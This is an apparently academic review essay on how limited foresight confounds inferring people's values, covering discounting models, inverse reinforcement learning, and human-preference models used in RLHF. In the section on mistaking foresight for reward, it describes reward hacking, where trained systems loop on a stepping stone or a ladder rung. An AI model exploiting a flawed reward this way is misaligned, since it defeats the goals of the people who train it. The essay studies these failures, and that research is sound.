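Here p is the chance that the exit is in this room. A searcher who fully accounts for the future has a γ of 1. Suppose a small room two steps away contains a quarter of the possible exit locations, and a large room four steps away in the opposite direction contains the rest. Not counting steps inside the rooms, visiting the small room first takes 2 + ¾ × 6 = 6.5 steps on average, and visiting the large room first takes 4 + ¼ × 6 = 5.5. Someone whose γ is below two thirds will visit the small room first because she gives too little weight to the walk back.

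Kryven and colleagues concluded that a limited horizon of this kind best explained how people departed from the shortest search. They could not rule out that people also misjudged probabilities or the sizes of the rooms. Because γ gradually reduces the weight of later steps, their result does not give a number of steps beyond which people stopped looking ahead.

### Exhaustive search or pruning?

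Snider and colleagues concluded that people examined every path within their horizon, while Huys and colleagues found that people pruned some of them. Snider and colleagues also tested whether participants used shortcuts, either looking only for the largest disks or avoiding the smallest. If the two disks on the left were worth 64 each and the two on the right were worth 1 and 81, a player who looked only for the largest disks would go right and earn 82 instead of 128. Snider and colleagues found that participants took nearly all the differences in size into account.

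Snider and colleagues think the difference comes from how people learned the values. Their participants could see what each disk was worth, while Huys and colleagues' volunteers had to remember where each move led and how much money it won or lost. This is plausible, but the tasks also differed in their losses. Even the smallest disk was worth a point, so no path of disks contained anything like a loss of 70 pence. Someone who stops thinking ahead when she imagines a large loss could therefore have examined every path.

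The number of possibilities also matters. Four rows of disks contain only 16 paths, and people may well be able to take in all of them at a glance. Nobody could do this with the harder boards that Amir and colleagues used. The evidence is consistent with people examining every possibility when there are few and only some when there are more, but no one has tested this by gradually enlarging a single task.

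### Efficient adaptation or costly reflex?

It is harder to reconcile the people who searched maps almost as well as possible with the people who ignored large gains behind large losses. One difference is that people searching the maps had to wait three seconds for each click, an obvious delay, so they could learn whether another click was worth it. For the volunteers with the six boxes, looking ahead took mental effort, and if they stopped at a loss, they never found out what they would have seen beyond it.

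Another possibility is that it is usually sensible to stop considering a plan once it reaches a large loss, as Sezener and colleagues' theory suggests. Most plans that begin with a large loss do not make up for it. Huys and colleagues placed a large gain after the loss, so a rule that works well elsewhere would look like a mistake in their experiment.

If pruning is an adaptation, people should gradually stop doing it where it keeps losing them money. Huys and colleagues analysed only 24 sequences per volunteer, after 24 practice sequences, which may be too few to break a lifelong habit. If people still pruned as much after several hundred sequences in which it lost them money, the habit would be much harder to call efficient.

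### From moves to years

All these experiments make planning easier than it usually is. Researchers supply the options, whereas Dr. Jill had to think of her drugs herself. The rules stay the same, every outcome has a number, and the whole problem takes seconds or minutes. Even so, people rarely examined everything. This supports the critics' claim that people cannot fully evaluate the future, and the evidence doesn't rely on imaginary people with millions of options.

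People can plan further ahead than they did in these experiments. Someone choosing a career can think for weeks, write down her options and ask people who have made the same choice. She can also plan in larger steps. In the disk experiment, four steps covered about four seconds. The worker who decides to train and then take an apprenticeship has looked only two steps ahead, but those steps cover three months, and another person might describe the same plan as 90 daily steps.

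The stakes in these experiments also differ from those in real life. Players of the disk game competed for points, and Huys and colleagues' volunteers could earn up to £20. A person might think much further ahead about her marriage or her health, or she might avoid the subject because it frightens her. Wei Ji Ma, one of the researchers who studied four-in-a-row, told Medical Xpress (2023) that it is "crucial that we connect planning in the laboratory to planning in real life". Researchers would then need a way to decide what counts as a step in decisions that have no defined moves.

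## Telling limited foresight from impatience and error

In the experiments on planning depth, researchers set the points or money for every outcome, so they knew roughly what participants wanted. Outside the laboratory, an observer usually has to infer both what a person values and how far ahead she looks, using the same choices. Suppose a woman takes a reward of 10 now instead of 15 two steps later. She may be impatient. With a discount factor of 0.8 per step, the later reward is worth 15 × 0.8² = 9.6 to her. Or she may care about the future as much as the present but never look two steps ahead, so she doesn't consider the 15. Or she may prefer the 15 and have chosen the 10 by mistake.

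Other offers can separate impatience from short foresight. The table compares an impatient woman with a patient one who looks only one step ahead.

| Alternative to 10 now | Impatient, discount factor 0.8 | Patient, looks one step ahead |
|---|---|---|
| 15 two steps later | Takes the 10 (15 is worth 9.6) | Takes the 10 |
| 1,000 two steps later | Waits (1,000 is worth 640) | Takes the 10 |
| 11 one step later | Takes the 10 (11 is worth 8.8) | Waits |

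An observer who assumed ordinary discounting could not explain the patient woman's choices, because she would need a discount factor below 0.1 to turn down the 1,000 and one above 0.9 to wait for the 11. The test has a practical weakness, because telling someone about a reward of 1,000 draws her attention to it, and she may then consider a consequence she would have overlooked in her own life.

### Treating short foresight as random error

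An observer could keep the assumption that people are patient and see far ahead, and put the rest down to error. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues describe the most common way of doing this, called Boltzmann rationality:

probability of a choice ∝ exp(β × its expected utility)

When β is zero, the woman chooses at random, and as β rises, she picks the best option more reliably. If she values the rewards at 10 and 15, her chance of taking the 10 is 1/(1 + e^(5β)), which is never more than a half. So if she takes the 10 nine times out of ten, random error cannot explain it. The observer has to conclude that she values the earlier reward more, by about 2.2/β, even if she is consistently making the same mistake.

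*Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) gives the example of someone who smokes every day, wants to quit and regrets each cigarette. A model could predict the smoking very well and still be wrong about what this person values.

They built a program that infers preferences, beliefs and discounting together. In one example, a person eats at a doughnut shop twice and at a vegetarian café once. A model that allows only for random error infers that she prefers doughnuts. Their program also allows for the possibility that she is tempted by whatever is close, and it puts the probability that she prefers the café at 0.59, which is only a little better than even but reverses the conclusion. Her route can provide further evidence. If she sets off towards the café and turns into a doughnut shop on the way, her path is odd whichever she prefers,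 but temptation would explain it.

### Treating short foresight as a kind of discounting

Ordinary discounting uses the same factor at every step, but other patterns are possible. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) represents limited foresight by giving every reward up to n steps away a weight of 1 and every later reward a weight of 0. The full-consequence model can therefore represent short foresight, at least formally. But ordinary discounting is the only kind that never leads a person to change her mind just because time has passed.

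Their example is a woman deciding whether to join a gym. Joining is worth −1, exercising −16, the later benefit 30, and going home 0. She discounts hyperbolically, weighting a reward t steps away by 1/(1 + t). At the start, joining and exercising is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1, so she joins, planning to exercise. Exercising is then worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, so she goes home. If she had foreseen this, she would not have joined.

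A patient woman who looks one step ahead makes the opposite mistake. She never joins, because she can see the fee and the exercise but not the benefit. If someone gave her a membership, the benefit would be only one step away when she decided whether to exercise, and she would go. So a gym could learn something about its customers by giving away a few memberships.

Even an observer who knows exactly how far ahead she looks may be unable to tell what she values. The second row below changes the numbers in the gym example.

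| Joining | Exercising | Later benefit | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | −16 | 30 | 13 |
| −15 | 14 | 0 | −1 |

With either set of values, the woman who looks one step ahead prefers not joining by 1 and, if she is already a member, prefers exercising by 14. She would therefore behave the same way under both, with the same rate of random error. But a friend who wanted to help her should persuade her to join if the first row is right and leave her alone if the second is.

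Skalse and Abate prove that the problem is general. Whenever the observed person's discount function differs from the one a helper wants to plan with, there are environments in which two sets of values lead to the same behaviour but call for different plans. If the two functions also give different weight to the very next step, this happens in nearly every environment. The proofs apply to an observer who sees only behaviour, so a friend who also knew that the membership fee was worth 1 to the woman could rule out the second row.

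### How a patient person can look impatient

People's foresight probably gets less reliable the further ahead they look, rather than stopping abruptly after a fixed number of steps. *Myopia and Discounting* (Gabaix and Laibson, 2017) shows that a person with this kind of foresight can appear impatient even if she cares about every moment equally.

In their model, the person imagines a future reward and gets a forecast, which equals the reward's true value plus random noise. She also knows what such rewards are usually worth. This is her prior, with mean μ and variance σ²ᵤ. The best estimate combines the two, weighting each by one divided by its variance, so the weight on the forecast is

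D = (1/noise variance) ÷ (1/noise variance + 1/σ²ᵤ) = 1 ÷ (1 + noise variance/σ²ᵤ)

and her estimate is

estimate = μ + D × (forecast − μ)

The noisier the forecast, the closer her estimate is to μ. Now suppose the noise variance grows in proportion to the delay t, so that it equals σ²ₑt. Writing α for σ²ₑ/σ²ᵤ gives

D(t) = 1/(1 + αt)

This is the formula for hyperbolic discounting. If μ is zero, her estimate of a reward averages D(t) times its true value, just as if she cared less about later rewards. With α at 0.3, she makes these estimates on average:

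| Steps until the earlier reward | Estimate of the 10 | Estimate of the 15, two steps later | Usual choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 9.4 | 10 |
| 1 | 7.7 | 7.9 | 15 |
| 10 | 2.5 | 3.3 | 15 |

When both rewards are far off, she plans to wait for the 15, but once the 10 is available, she takes it. Psychologists often attribute such reversals to a failure of self-control. Here, she changes her choice because she sees the 10 clearly and the 15 only dimly.

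An observer cannot tell this woman from an impatient one by raising the later reward to 1,000. Her estimate would average 625, so she would wait, as the impatient woman does. The test detects only foresight that stops completely. Gabaix and Laibson imagine a "confused social scientist" who knows how often such people choose the earlier reward but assumes that they discount. The scientist's estimated discount function would match D(t), and the model would fit the choices perfectly, although these people do not discount.

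The resemblance is less close when μ is not zero. Suppose a driver sees a pothole far ahead. Steering around it would cost 2 and hitting it would cost 4, but she sees it poorly and knows that the average pothole costs only 1 to hit (μ = 1). If the noise variance is nine times the prior variance, she gives her forecast a weight of 0.1, and her estimate of the cost averages 1 + 0.1 × 3 = 1.3. Since this is less than 2, she drives on and hits the pothole. She does so because she underestimated the damage, not because she cared less about damage that was a few seconds away.

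A positive μ can make a person look forward to something she will dislike. If μ is 1 and α is 0.1, her estimate of an event worth −1 averages zero when it is ten steps away and 0.5 at thirty steps. Ordinary impatience makes a distant misfortune seem smaller but never turns it into a benefit. Gabaix and Laibson think μ will often be close to zero, partly because good and bad events are both common, so this difference may be hard to find in practice.

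### Does thinking longer make people more patient?

If poor forecasts cause apparent impatience, people should seem more patient when they know more or have longer to think. Gabaix and Laibson collect much evidence for this. In one experiment, people who had an hour to consider how to divide a task between now and later divided it more patiently than people who had to decide at once. Monkeys seemed to discount rewards by 10% a second in an abstract task on a screen, but hardly at all when the screen showed a similar problem as a search for food. The monkeys' concern for their own future is unlikely to have changed so much between the two displays.

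But longer thought could affect people in a different way. Noor and Takeoka (2026), in *Constrained Optimal Discounting*, suggest that caring about one's future self takes mental effort. The person in their model has no doubts about what the later reward is worth. She chooses how much weight D to give it, up to a maximum of 1, by comparing the weighted reward with the effort:

D × reward − effort needed for D

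Suppose the effort is 15D². The best weight is then the reward divided by 30, up to the maximum. She gives a reward of 15 a weight of one half, which makes it worth 7.5, so she takes 10 now. If both rewards are ten times larger, she gives the 150 its full weight and waits for it. Someone with a fixed discount factor of 0.8 would still take the earlier reward, because 150 × 0.64 is 96, which is less than the 100 available now.

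This theory also predicts that people will be more patient when the stakes are high and less patient when they are distracted. These findings count against a fixed discount factor, but they do not show whether thinking improves people's forecasts or makes them care more about the future. Asking people how much they expect to enjoy the later reward could help distinguish the two. If their forecasts are the problem, they should underestimate their enjoyment, whereas if caring takes effort, they could predict it correctly and still give it little weight.

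Noor and Takeoka also describe what happens when a person runs out of mental capacity. She may prefer 300 two periods from now to 100 now. Adding 200 in the next period to both options should not change her choice. But thinking about the 200 may leave her less capacity to think about the 300, and she may switch to the 100. They show that such a switch reveals a limit on capacity only if total effort is the sum of the effort for each period. Otherwise, the way the efforts combine could produce the same switch.

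A person's willingness to restrict her own future options is another clue. A hyperbolic discounter who expects to give in to temptation would pay to remove the earlier reward. The patient woman with noisy forecasts would not, because she expects to learn more and wants to be free to act on it. Gabaix and Laibson report that most experiments find only a weak desire for such restrictions. This fits their theory, but it is equally consistent with hyperbolic discounting by people who do not expect to give in.

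### Why behaviour alone cannot settle what someone values

All these tests compare a few specified explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, ask what an observer could conclude without narrowing the list first. They call any procedure that turns a reward function into behaviour a planner, and prove that

for any behaviour and any reward function, some planner produces that behaviour from that reward function

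The one-line proof uses the planner that produces this behaviour whatever the reward function is. More observation cannot help, because the theorem already assumes the observer knows what the person would do in every situation.

Someone who always takes the 10 might value money and look only one step ahead. She might also value nothing and take the 10 anyway, or hate money and always fail to avoid it. Or she might never look beyond the present act and get a reward of 1 for whatever she does, an explanation that fits everyone, including people who plan for decades. Offering her 1,000 to wait does not get around the theorem, because if she waits, she may be an impatient person with long foresight or a short-sighted one who looks further ahead only when the reward is large.

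Scientists usually deal with this kind of problem by preferring the simplest explanation that fits. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that would produce an explanation, and find that preferring simpler explanations does not help. The explanation that the person values nothing is about as short as possible, because it needs little more than a description of her behaviour. They argue, but do not prove, that a realistic account is longer because it has to include how strongly each bias affects her. Their case does not depend on this point, because an explanation grows hardly any longer when both the values and the planner are reversed, so that she wants the opposite and always fails to get it.

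They conclude that an observer needs "normative assumptions" about what people are likely to value or what counts as a reasonable way to pursue it. People seem to share many of these already. Evans and colleagues showed 120 people the routes to the café and the doughnut shop, along with earlier trips that suggested a preference for the café, and the participants rated temptation as the most plausible explanation. They could not have learned from the routes alone that people sometimes act against their own preferences.

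Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose resource rationality as the extra assumption. If people make fairly good use of limited time and thought, an observer can dismiss the idea that someone is working hard to get what she least wants, and can give more weight to choices made after longer deliberation. But the assumption doesn't distinguish impatience from limited foresight. A woman who takes the 10 could be impatient, or she could find looking two steps ahead too much effort, and either is consistent with making fairly good use of her time and thought. Armstrong and Mindermann also think it would be extremely difficult to work out in practice which biases make good use of limited computation.

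### Inferring depth and values from how people cross roads

Researchers who use inverse reinforcement learning on real data make much narrower assumptions, and how far ahead they assume people plan affects the values they infer. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Planning Horizons*, Yao, Pan and colleagues (2024) consider several experts who share a reward function but discount the future at different, unknown rates. Not knowing the rates increases the number of reward functions that fit the experts' behavior, so their algorithms look for one shared reward function and a separate discount factor for each expert.

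Trying several planning depths and choosing the one that works best may not reveal the person's own. In *On the Effective Horizon of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Xu, Doshi-Velez and Hsu (2023) found that assuming a shorter future than the true one often gives better estimates of the reward function. With little data, an algorithm that considers a long future is more likely to overfit, as the commuter would have done by relying on her first few trips. A short horizon may therefore work best even for data from someone who looks far ahead.

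Kim, Jeong and colleagues, in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making* (November 2026), let the depth of foresight change with the situation. They used records of 52 people guiding a figure across simulated roads and 47 people overtaking cars on a simulated highway. Their method learns one reward function and several ways of acting on it. Each way adds up rewards over a different number of steps and uses a learned estimate for everything after that. The method then learns how to mix them in each situation. The table gives the share of moments when each method's most likely action matched the person's, in traffic kept out of the training data.

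| Method | Crossing roads | Highway |
|---|---|---|
| Standard method, no limit on foresight | 0.549 | 0.629 |
| One depth throughout | 0.610 | 0.654 |
| A mix of depths, fixed for each episode | 0.617 | 0.675 |
| A mix of depths that varies with the situation | 0.647 | 0.718 |
| Direct imitation, with no values inferred | 0.689 | 0.794 |

Letting the mix vary within an episode accounts for 3 to 4 percentage points of the improvement. This is fairly good evidence that a model with changing depth describes these people better than one with constant depth.

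It is much weaker evidence about what they value. The most accurate method in the table learned only which actions people tend to take, and on the highway, a simple rule based on the time to a collision did just as well. The better predictions also didn't come with very different values. The reward functions from the standard method and the new one had an average correlation of about 0.75 for crossing roads and 0.86 for the highway, not much lower than the correlation between two runs of the same method. Perhaps the standard method was already roughly right about people's values and wrong about their planning. But both methods could also make the same mistake, and Kim and colleagues had no independent record of what participants wanted at each moment.

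The inferred values make some sense. Kim and colleagues compared moving forward with standing still in ten kinds of situation on the road. The inferred reward function favoured moving forward in all ten, while participants more often stood still in six. We would expect this of people who want to cross and are waiting for a gap. A reward function that simply assigned higher values to whatever people did most often would have favoured standing still in those six.

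A learned estimate covers the future beyond the inferred depth, so a depth of five steps does not mean that a person ignored the sixth. The researchers also fixed the discount factor at 0.99, so impatience could show up as short foresight. They call the depth a "model-derived proxy" and suggest testing it by putting the same person under time pressure. If the inferred depth did not fall, it would probably be measuring something other than foresight.

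### Values and planning limits in language models

The same problem arises when researchers try to find out what a language model values. A model that contributes little to a shared fund may give little weight to other players, or it may fail to consider how its contribution will affect later rounds. Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts, in *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (October 2026), estimate both possibilities together. They assume that a model cares to some degree about its own payoff, its partner's payoff, the gap between them and the environment. It may also discount later rounds, look only one step ahead on some decisions, choose inconsistently, tend to repeat its last action, or sometimes choose at random. Leaving out the last two habits, the chance of an action is

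(1 − ω) × chance if it plans to the end + ω × chance if it looks one step ahead

where ω is the share of decisions on which it looks only one step ahead.

Three language models played three games with a partner whose strategy they knew. In the first, players contributed to a common fund; in the second, they paid to avoid a shared loss; and in the third, they drew on a resource that could run out. The games lasted one to five rounds, which helps separate values from planning. In the last round, players have nothing left to plan for, so neither discounting nor short foresight can explain a selfish choice.

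Abels and colleagues also gave the models standard tests of preference, in which each decision stands alone. All three valued their partner's payoff about as much as their own in these tests, but gave it almost no weight in the games. They also chose more selfishly in the last round than the researchers expected based on the tests, so poor planning cannot fully explain the difference. Estimates from one game did help predict choices in the others, and allowing for imperfect planning improved the predictions.

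These estimates also depend on assumptions. The researchers first assumed that the models probably planned to the end and discounted little, and they revised this only as far as the models' choices required. They could partly check the results by telling the models what to value, which is harder to do with people. Across 23 sets of instructions, the inferred values correlated strongly with the intended ones (0.87 to 0.92 in the three games).

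The check was less successful for models told to care only about the environment. Their inferred environmental weight should have been 1, but it averaged 0.99 in the loss-avoidance game and 0.42 in the shared-resource game. The models may have followed the instruction less closely in the shared-resource game. But taking less of the resource can also increase a player's own earnings, so a model that cared only about the environment would sometimes have made the same choice as one that cared only about money.

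## What choices between short episodes reveal about long-run goals

Developers of AI systems can ask a person what she wants as well as observe what she does. Nobody can compare two endless histories, so developers show her two short episodes, such as clips of a robot crossing a room, and ask which she prefers. A program looks for a reward function that fits thousands of such answers, and the AI system then learns to collect as much of that reward as it can. Developers call this reinforcement learning from human feedback.

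The finished system acts over a much longer future than any episode covers. A person who prefers one episode to another may like what happens in it or where it seems to be heading. Training that assumes the wrong reason can teach a program the wrong goal.

### Three ways to score an episode

Most of these programs assume that the person scores each episode, perhaps without noticing, and uses the scores to choose between episodes by Boltzmann rationality. With β at 1, she picks episode A over episode B 73% of the time if A scores 1 point higher, and 95% of the time if A scores 3 points higher.

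The simplest score is the partial return, which Paul Christiano and colleagues popularised in 2017. It is the sum of the rewards inside the episode:

partial return = R₁ + R₂ + … + Rₙ

This attributes no foresight to the person. Nothing after the last frame affects her answer.

Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, proposed that people judge an episode by its regret, or how far it falls short of the best possible course. When every act has a certain result,

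regret = V*(start) − (R₁ + … + Rₙ + V*(end))

where V* is the value of a situation to someone who acts perfectly from then on. An episode made up entirely of best moves has a regret of zero. Some researchers reverse the sign and call the result cumulative advantage. To answer this way, a person needs the correct value of every situation she sees, which takes nearly as much foresight as the full-consequence model.

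Marklund and Van Roy (2024), in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, prefer the bootstrapped return:

bootstrapped return = R₁ + … + Rₙ + V(end)

Here V is the person's own estimate of the reward still to come. She needs some view of what will follow, but it may be wrong. A chess player who watches clips of a few moves from the middle of a game can prefer the one she thinks leaves White in the stronger position, even if she is mistaken.

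*SP3O* (2026) describes a model between partial return and regret. Under this model, the person comparing clips has to understand how the system will continue to behave, which she may be able to work out from the clips, but she does not have to know the best possible course.

### The car and the wall

Knox and colleagues illustrate the difference with two clips of a fast car near a brick wall. In one, the car starts safe and ends about to crash. In the other, it starts in danger and escapes with a scrape. Suppose a scrape carries a penalty of 1 and a crash a penalty of 100.

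| Clip | Rewards inside | V* at the start | V* at the end | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heads for the wall | 0 | 0 | −100 | 100 |
| Escapes with a scrape | −1 | −1 | 0 | 0 |

The car that is about to crash has the higher partial return, but most people would presumably say the car that escaped did better, as its lower regret indicates.

When results depend on luck, regret measures the quality of the decision. Someone who judges by regret prefers a clip of a man keeping his money to a clip of a man buying a lottery ticket and winning, because the ticket was a bad bet. Someone who judges by partial return or bootstrapped return prefers the clip of the winner. Knox and colleagues suspect that people can judge either way, depending on their training and on how researchers ask the question.

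### Whether the answers determine the goal

Suppose a person said which episode she preferred in every possible pair, as many times as asked. Knox and colleagues prove that if she chose by regret, her answers would determine which ways of acting are best. They also prove that there are three kinds of case in which answers based on partial return can fail to determine this.

Choices between short episodes may not show whether a person would want a risk taken. Suppose a safe act is worth 0, and a risky act has an even chance of winning some amount or losing 10, so the risk is worth taking only if the prize is above 10. A person who answers by partial return and never makes a mistake ranks winning above safety and safety above losing, whether the prize is 9 or 11, so her answers don't distinguish the two cases. If she answered by regret and the prize were 11, she would prefer even the losing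 gamble to the safe act. Occasional mistakes help the partial-return model here, because people make more of them when two scores are close, so the frequency of mistakes shows how large the differences are.

Mistakes in a person's answers do not help when a task can end early. Suppose a robot loses 1 for every step it takes to reach a goal. Adding 2 to the reward for every step changes the partial returns of two equally long episodes by the same amount, so the person's answers stay the same. But the robot now gains 1 per step, so it does best by never reaching the goal. The remaining failure occurs when each episode is a single step, because the answers then don't show how much the person discounts later rewards.

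### What people's answers look like

Knox and colleagues tested the models on choices made by people who watched a delivery van move around a 10-by-10 grid. Reaching the destination earned $50, hitting a sheep cost $50, and roads, coins and roadblocks had smaller effects. Participants first learned the rules and drove the van themselves. Removing those who had misunderstood the task left 1,812 choices from 50 people.

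The regret model predicted these choices slightly better. Its average error was 0.57, against 0.62 for the partial-return model, on a scale where lower is better and random guessing scores 0.69. In rough terms, this means the regret model typically gave a probability of 57% to the answer a person chose, and the partial-return model gave it 54%. Among pairs with the same difference in partial return, people also tended to favour the clip in which the van's prospects improved more.

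The regret model assumes that people can recognise the best course. Knox and colleagues expect this to be less true where people have less expertise. They designed the delivery game so that bad driving would be easy to spot but the best route would often be hard to find. The model's success there suggests that it can still work when its assumption is partly violated. But the choices of someone with only a rough sense of whether the van was getting closer to its destination would also have fitted regret better than partial return. So the experiment is good evidence that people consider what happens after the clip ends, but much weaker evidence that they predict it correctly.

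### Training people to fit the model

Researchers can also keep the preference model as it is and try to change how people answer. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) tried this with the delivery game in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*. When they displayed each clip's partial return or regret on the screen, people's answers clearly shifted towards the preferences implied by the number they saw. Developers could not do this in practice, because calculating these numbers requires the reward function they are trying to learn.

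Teaching people to calculate either partial return or regret also worked, with ten people in each group. The researchers then taught new groups in the delivery game and tested them in a spaceship game. People who had learned partial return still answered more in line with it than untrained people did, but those who had learned regret showed no such improvement and reported more trouble concentrating and following the method. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues think the calculation tired them out. Untrained people's answers already fitted regret fairly well, so people may find it easier to judge an episode's prospects by intuition than by arithmetic.

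The easiest change was to reword the question. Asking people "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" instead of which path they preferred moved their answers slightly towards partial return. Asking "Which path reflects better decision-making?" had no clear effect, though nine people in each group could easily have been too few to detect one.

Training people to report only the rewards inside a clip could make their limited foresight irrelevant, but in the delivery game it led to worse learned rewards, even though people's answers fitted the partial-return model better. The researchers think this happened because the model does not determine the goal. In a game like chess, where the only reward comes at the end, every clip from the middle of the game has the same partial return, so a perfectly trained person would have no preference to report.

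The training was meant to change how people use their values without changing the values themselves. In these experiments, the researchers could check whether it had done so because they had told participants what to value, but a developer who trains people to compare robots or chatbots usually can't check this.

### When a program mistakes foresight for reward

*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) gives the example of Alice, who chooses vegetables over ice cream because she thinks they are healthier. An assistant that ignores her foresight will conclude that she prefers the taste of vegetables and cook them more often, when it could instead look for healthier ice cream.

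They prove that a program can learn a person's value function, plus a constant, and treat it as the reward. This happens when people answer by bootstrapped return but the program assumes partial return, each question compares two single steps from the same situation, and the questions link all the situations together. With longer episodes, the program learns a mixture of the value function and the reward.

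Even a slight mixture can be disastrous. Suppose a system waits 100 steps on average for an opportunity, spends one step on a stepping stone with a reward of −1, then reaches a goal with a reward of 100 and goes back to waiting. It earns 99 every 102 steps, or about 0.97 a step. It can also stay on the stepping stone indefinitely. If the program wrongly gives the stepping stone a reward of 5, staying there appears to earn 5 a step, while continuing the cycle appears to earn only (5 + 100) ÷ 102, or about 1.03. The system therefore stays on the stepping stone and actually receives −1 at every step, which is the worst it could do.

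Something similar happened in a 2018 experiment with the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*. The player has to use a ladder to get a key. A system trained on a learned reward function climbed to the top rung and stayed there.

Mistaking regret for reward does less damage. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023) explain in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward* that the best move in any situation has an advantage of exactly zero and every other move has less, so a system gains nothing by lingering. In practice, however, the learned values contain errors, and if those for the moves around a loop add up to slightly more than zero, a system that sums them can circle forever.

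Their analysis also makes sense of how ChatGPT and several similar systems were trained. Developers trained these systems to choose each reply as if nothing after it mattered, which amounts to a discount factor of zero. This would be odd if people's answers reflected only immediate reward. But someone who prefers a reply because of where it will take the conversation has already taken the future into account, so a system that picks the reply she would prefer does not need to do so separately.

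### A false belief about the map

These results leave a choice between a model in which people ignore the future and one in which they see it perfectly. Marklund and Van Roy show how both models go wrong when a person is mistaken about the future. In their example, a person wants a robot to reach some treasure quickly but wrongly believes that the grid wraps around, so that a robot leaving on the left reappears on the right.

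As an invented example, suppose the grid is a row of seven cells. The treasure is in cell 7 and worth 10, each step costs 1, and the robot starts in cell 2. In episode A it moves one step left, to cell 1. In episode B it moves two steps right, to cell 4. From cell 1 the treasure is actually six steps away, so the rest of the journey is worth 10 − 6 = 4. The person who believes the grid wraps around thinks the treasure is one step away, and so values the rest of the journey at 10 − 1 = 9. From cell 4 the treasure is three steps away on either view, so the value is 10 − 3 = 7.

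| Way of judging | Episode A | Episode B | Preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial return | −1 | −2 | A |
| Regret, with the true map | 2 | 0 | B |
| Bootstrapped return, with the true map | −1 + 4 = 3 | −2 + 7 = 5 | B |
| Bootstrapped return, believing the row wraps | −1 + 9 = 8 | −2 + 7 = 5 | A |

The mistaken person chooses A. A program that assumes partial return can explain this by the penalty for the extra step in B, which happens to be correct. But it infers the wrong reward when she compares one step left with one step right. She scores these at 8 and 6, but they are equally long, so the program has to conclude that something about the left edge is rewarding.

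A program that assumes regret and is given the true map also assumes that she knows the map, so it fits her choice with rewards that would make going left best. A one-off prize of 5 in cell 1 would explain the choice exactly, because A would then have a regret of 0 and B a regret of 3, just as they do on her false map. A robot that planned with this prize included would go left to collect it before heading for the treasure, and would finish with 3 instead of 5.

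A program that assumes bootstrapped return can attribute her choice to a high estimate for cell 1. One answer can't establish this, but others can help. Suppose she compares going straight from cell 2 to cell 4 with going to cell 1 first and then to cell 4. Both episodes end at cell 4, so her estimate of what follows cancels out, and she prefers the direct route only because the other takes two extra steps. The program can learn what the treasure is worth to her from episodes that reach it. It can then keep her rewards, discard her estimate for cell 1, and use the true map to send the robot right.

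Marklund and Van Roy tried this with two simulated people who wanted a robot to reach the same corner of a 5-by-5 grid. Only one of them believed that the grid wrapped around. The program recovered nearly the same reward function from both, but it needed about 15,000 comparisons from each to reduce the typical error to a tenth of the range between the lowest and highest rewards. A real person who took ten seconds over each comparison would need about 42 hours. Because the simulated people answered exactly as the model assumes, the test shows that the method can work but doesn't show whether it suits real people.

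Learning was faster when both episodes ended in the same cell. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) uses whole courses of action that begin and end in the same state, which removes the person's estimate altogether. But when the person prefers one long course to another, it is harder to tell which steps made the difference.

### What the alignment theorem assumes

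Marklund and Van Roy support their model with a theorem about a person's preferences between endless futures, including gambles between them. The theorem assumes two axioms.

- Reward axiom: some reward function accounts for all her preferences between endless futures.
- Alignment axiom: she has one picture of how things continue after any episode. She prefers one episode to another exactly when she prefers the endless future that begins with it and continues according to that picture.

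According to the theorem, some combination of rewards and estimates accounts for all her choices between episodes. In any such combination, the rewards also rank endless futures as she would.

With enough comparisons between episodes of different lengths, a program can tell her rewards apart from her estimate of the future, even if that estimate is wildly wrong. This works because the estimate counts only once, at the end of an episode, while rewards count at every step. If she thinks cell 1 is worth 9 instead of 4, her mistake adds 5 to the score of any episode that ends there, whether it lasts one step or a thousand.

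The method also works if people answer by partial return, since the program can set every estimate to zero. But if they answer by regret and calculate it from a false map, none of the three models is sure to recover their goals, because the false belief affects the score of every step and the program cannot separate it from the rewards.

The reward axiom brings back much of the full-consequence model. It requires a fact about which of any two endless futures a person prefers, even though nobody has to list or compare them. Feldman doubted that there was such a fact even about the single histories that Dr. Jill had never considered, and someone with only partial preferences may have no complete ranking to recover. The axiom also requires the value of a future to be a sum of separate rewards, which is awkward for preferences such as wanting to keep a promise. It rules out impatience too, since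 a person who satisfies it always prefers 15 in two steps to 10 now, all else being equal. Marklund and Van Roy assume the axiom so that they can concentrate on the link between episodes and futures, and they suggest deriving it from more basic axioms, as Savage did.

### Does a person have one picture of the future?

The alignment axiom is easier to test, and there is already some evidence against it. In *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025) asked people to compare pairs of clips of a self-driving car, one showing faster driving and the other more cautious driving. One group had first watched the car drive well, and another had watched it drift across lanes and crash. The second group preferred cautious driving more often.

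The effect was small, each group had 46 people, and neither group differed clearly from people who had seen no video. The researchers also used only answers that people gave with extremely high confidence. Still, the experiment suggests that a single video can change the future a person imagines, and therefore their answers. It does not show that anyone was inconsistent, because each person saw only one of the videos. A program could account for the difference by learning separate estimates for each group.

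A person whose beliefs about the grid change between questions is a harder case. If she believed on Monday that the row of cells wrapped around, and on Tuesday that it didn't, she would score episodes A and B at 8 and 5 on Monday and at 3 and 5 on Tuesday. No single estimate for cell 1 fits both answers. If her beliefs changed at random, the program might treat the conflict as ordinary error. But an episode can change what she believes. If she saw the robot hit the left wall and stop, she would learn that the grid did not wrap, and her estimate would then depend on what she had just seen as well as on where the robot ended up. Marklund and Van Roy suggest extending the model to people who are uncertain about the world and learn from the episodes.

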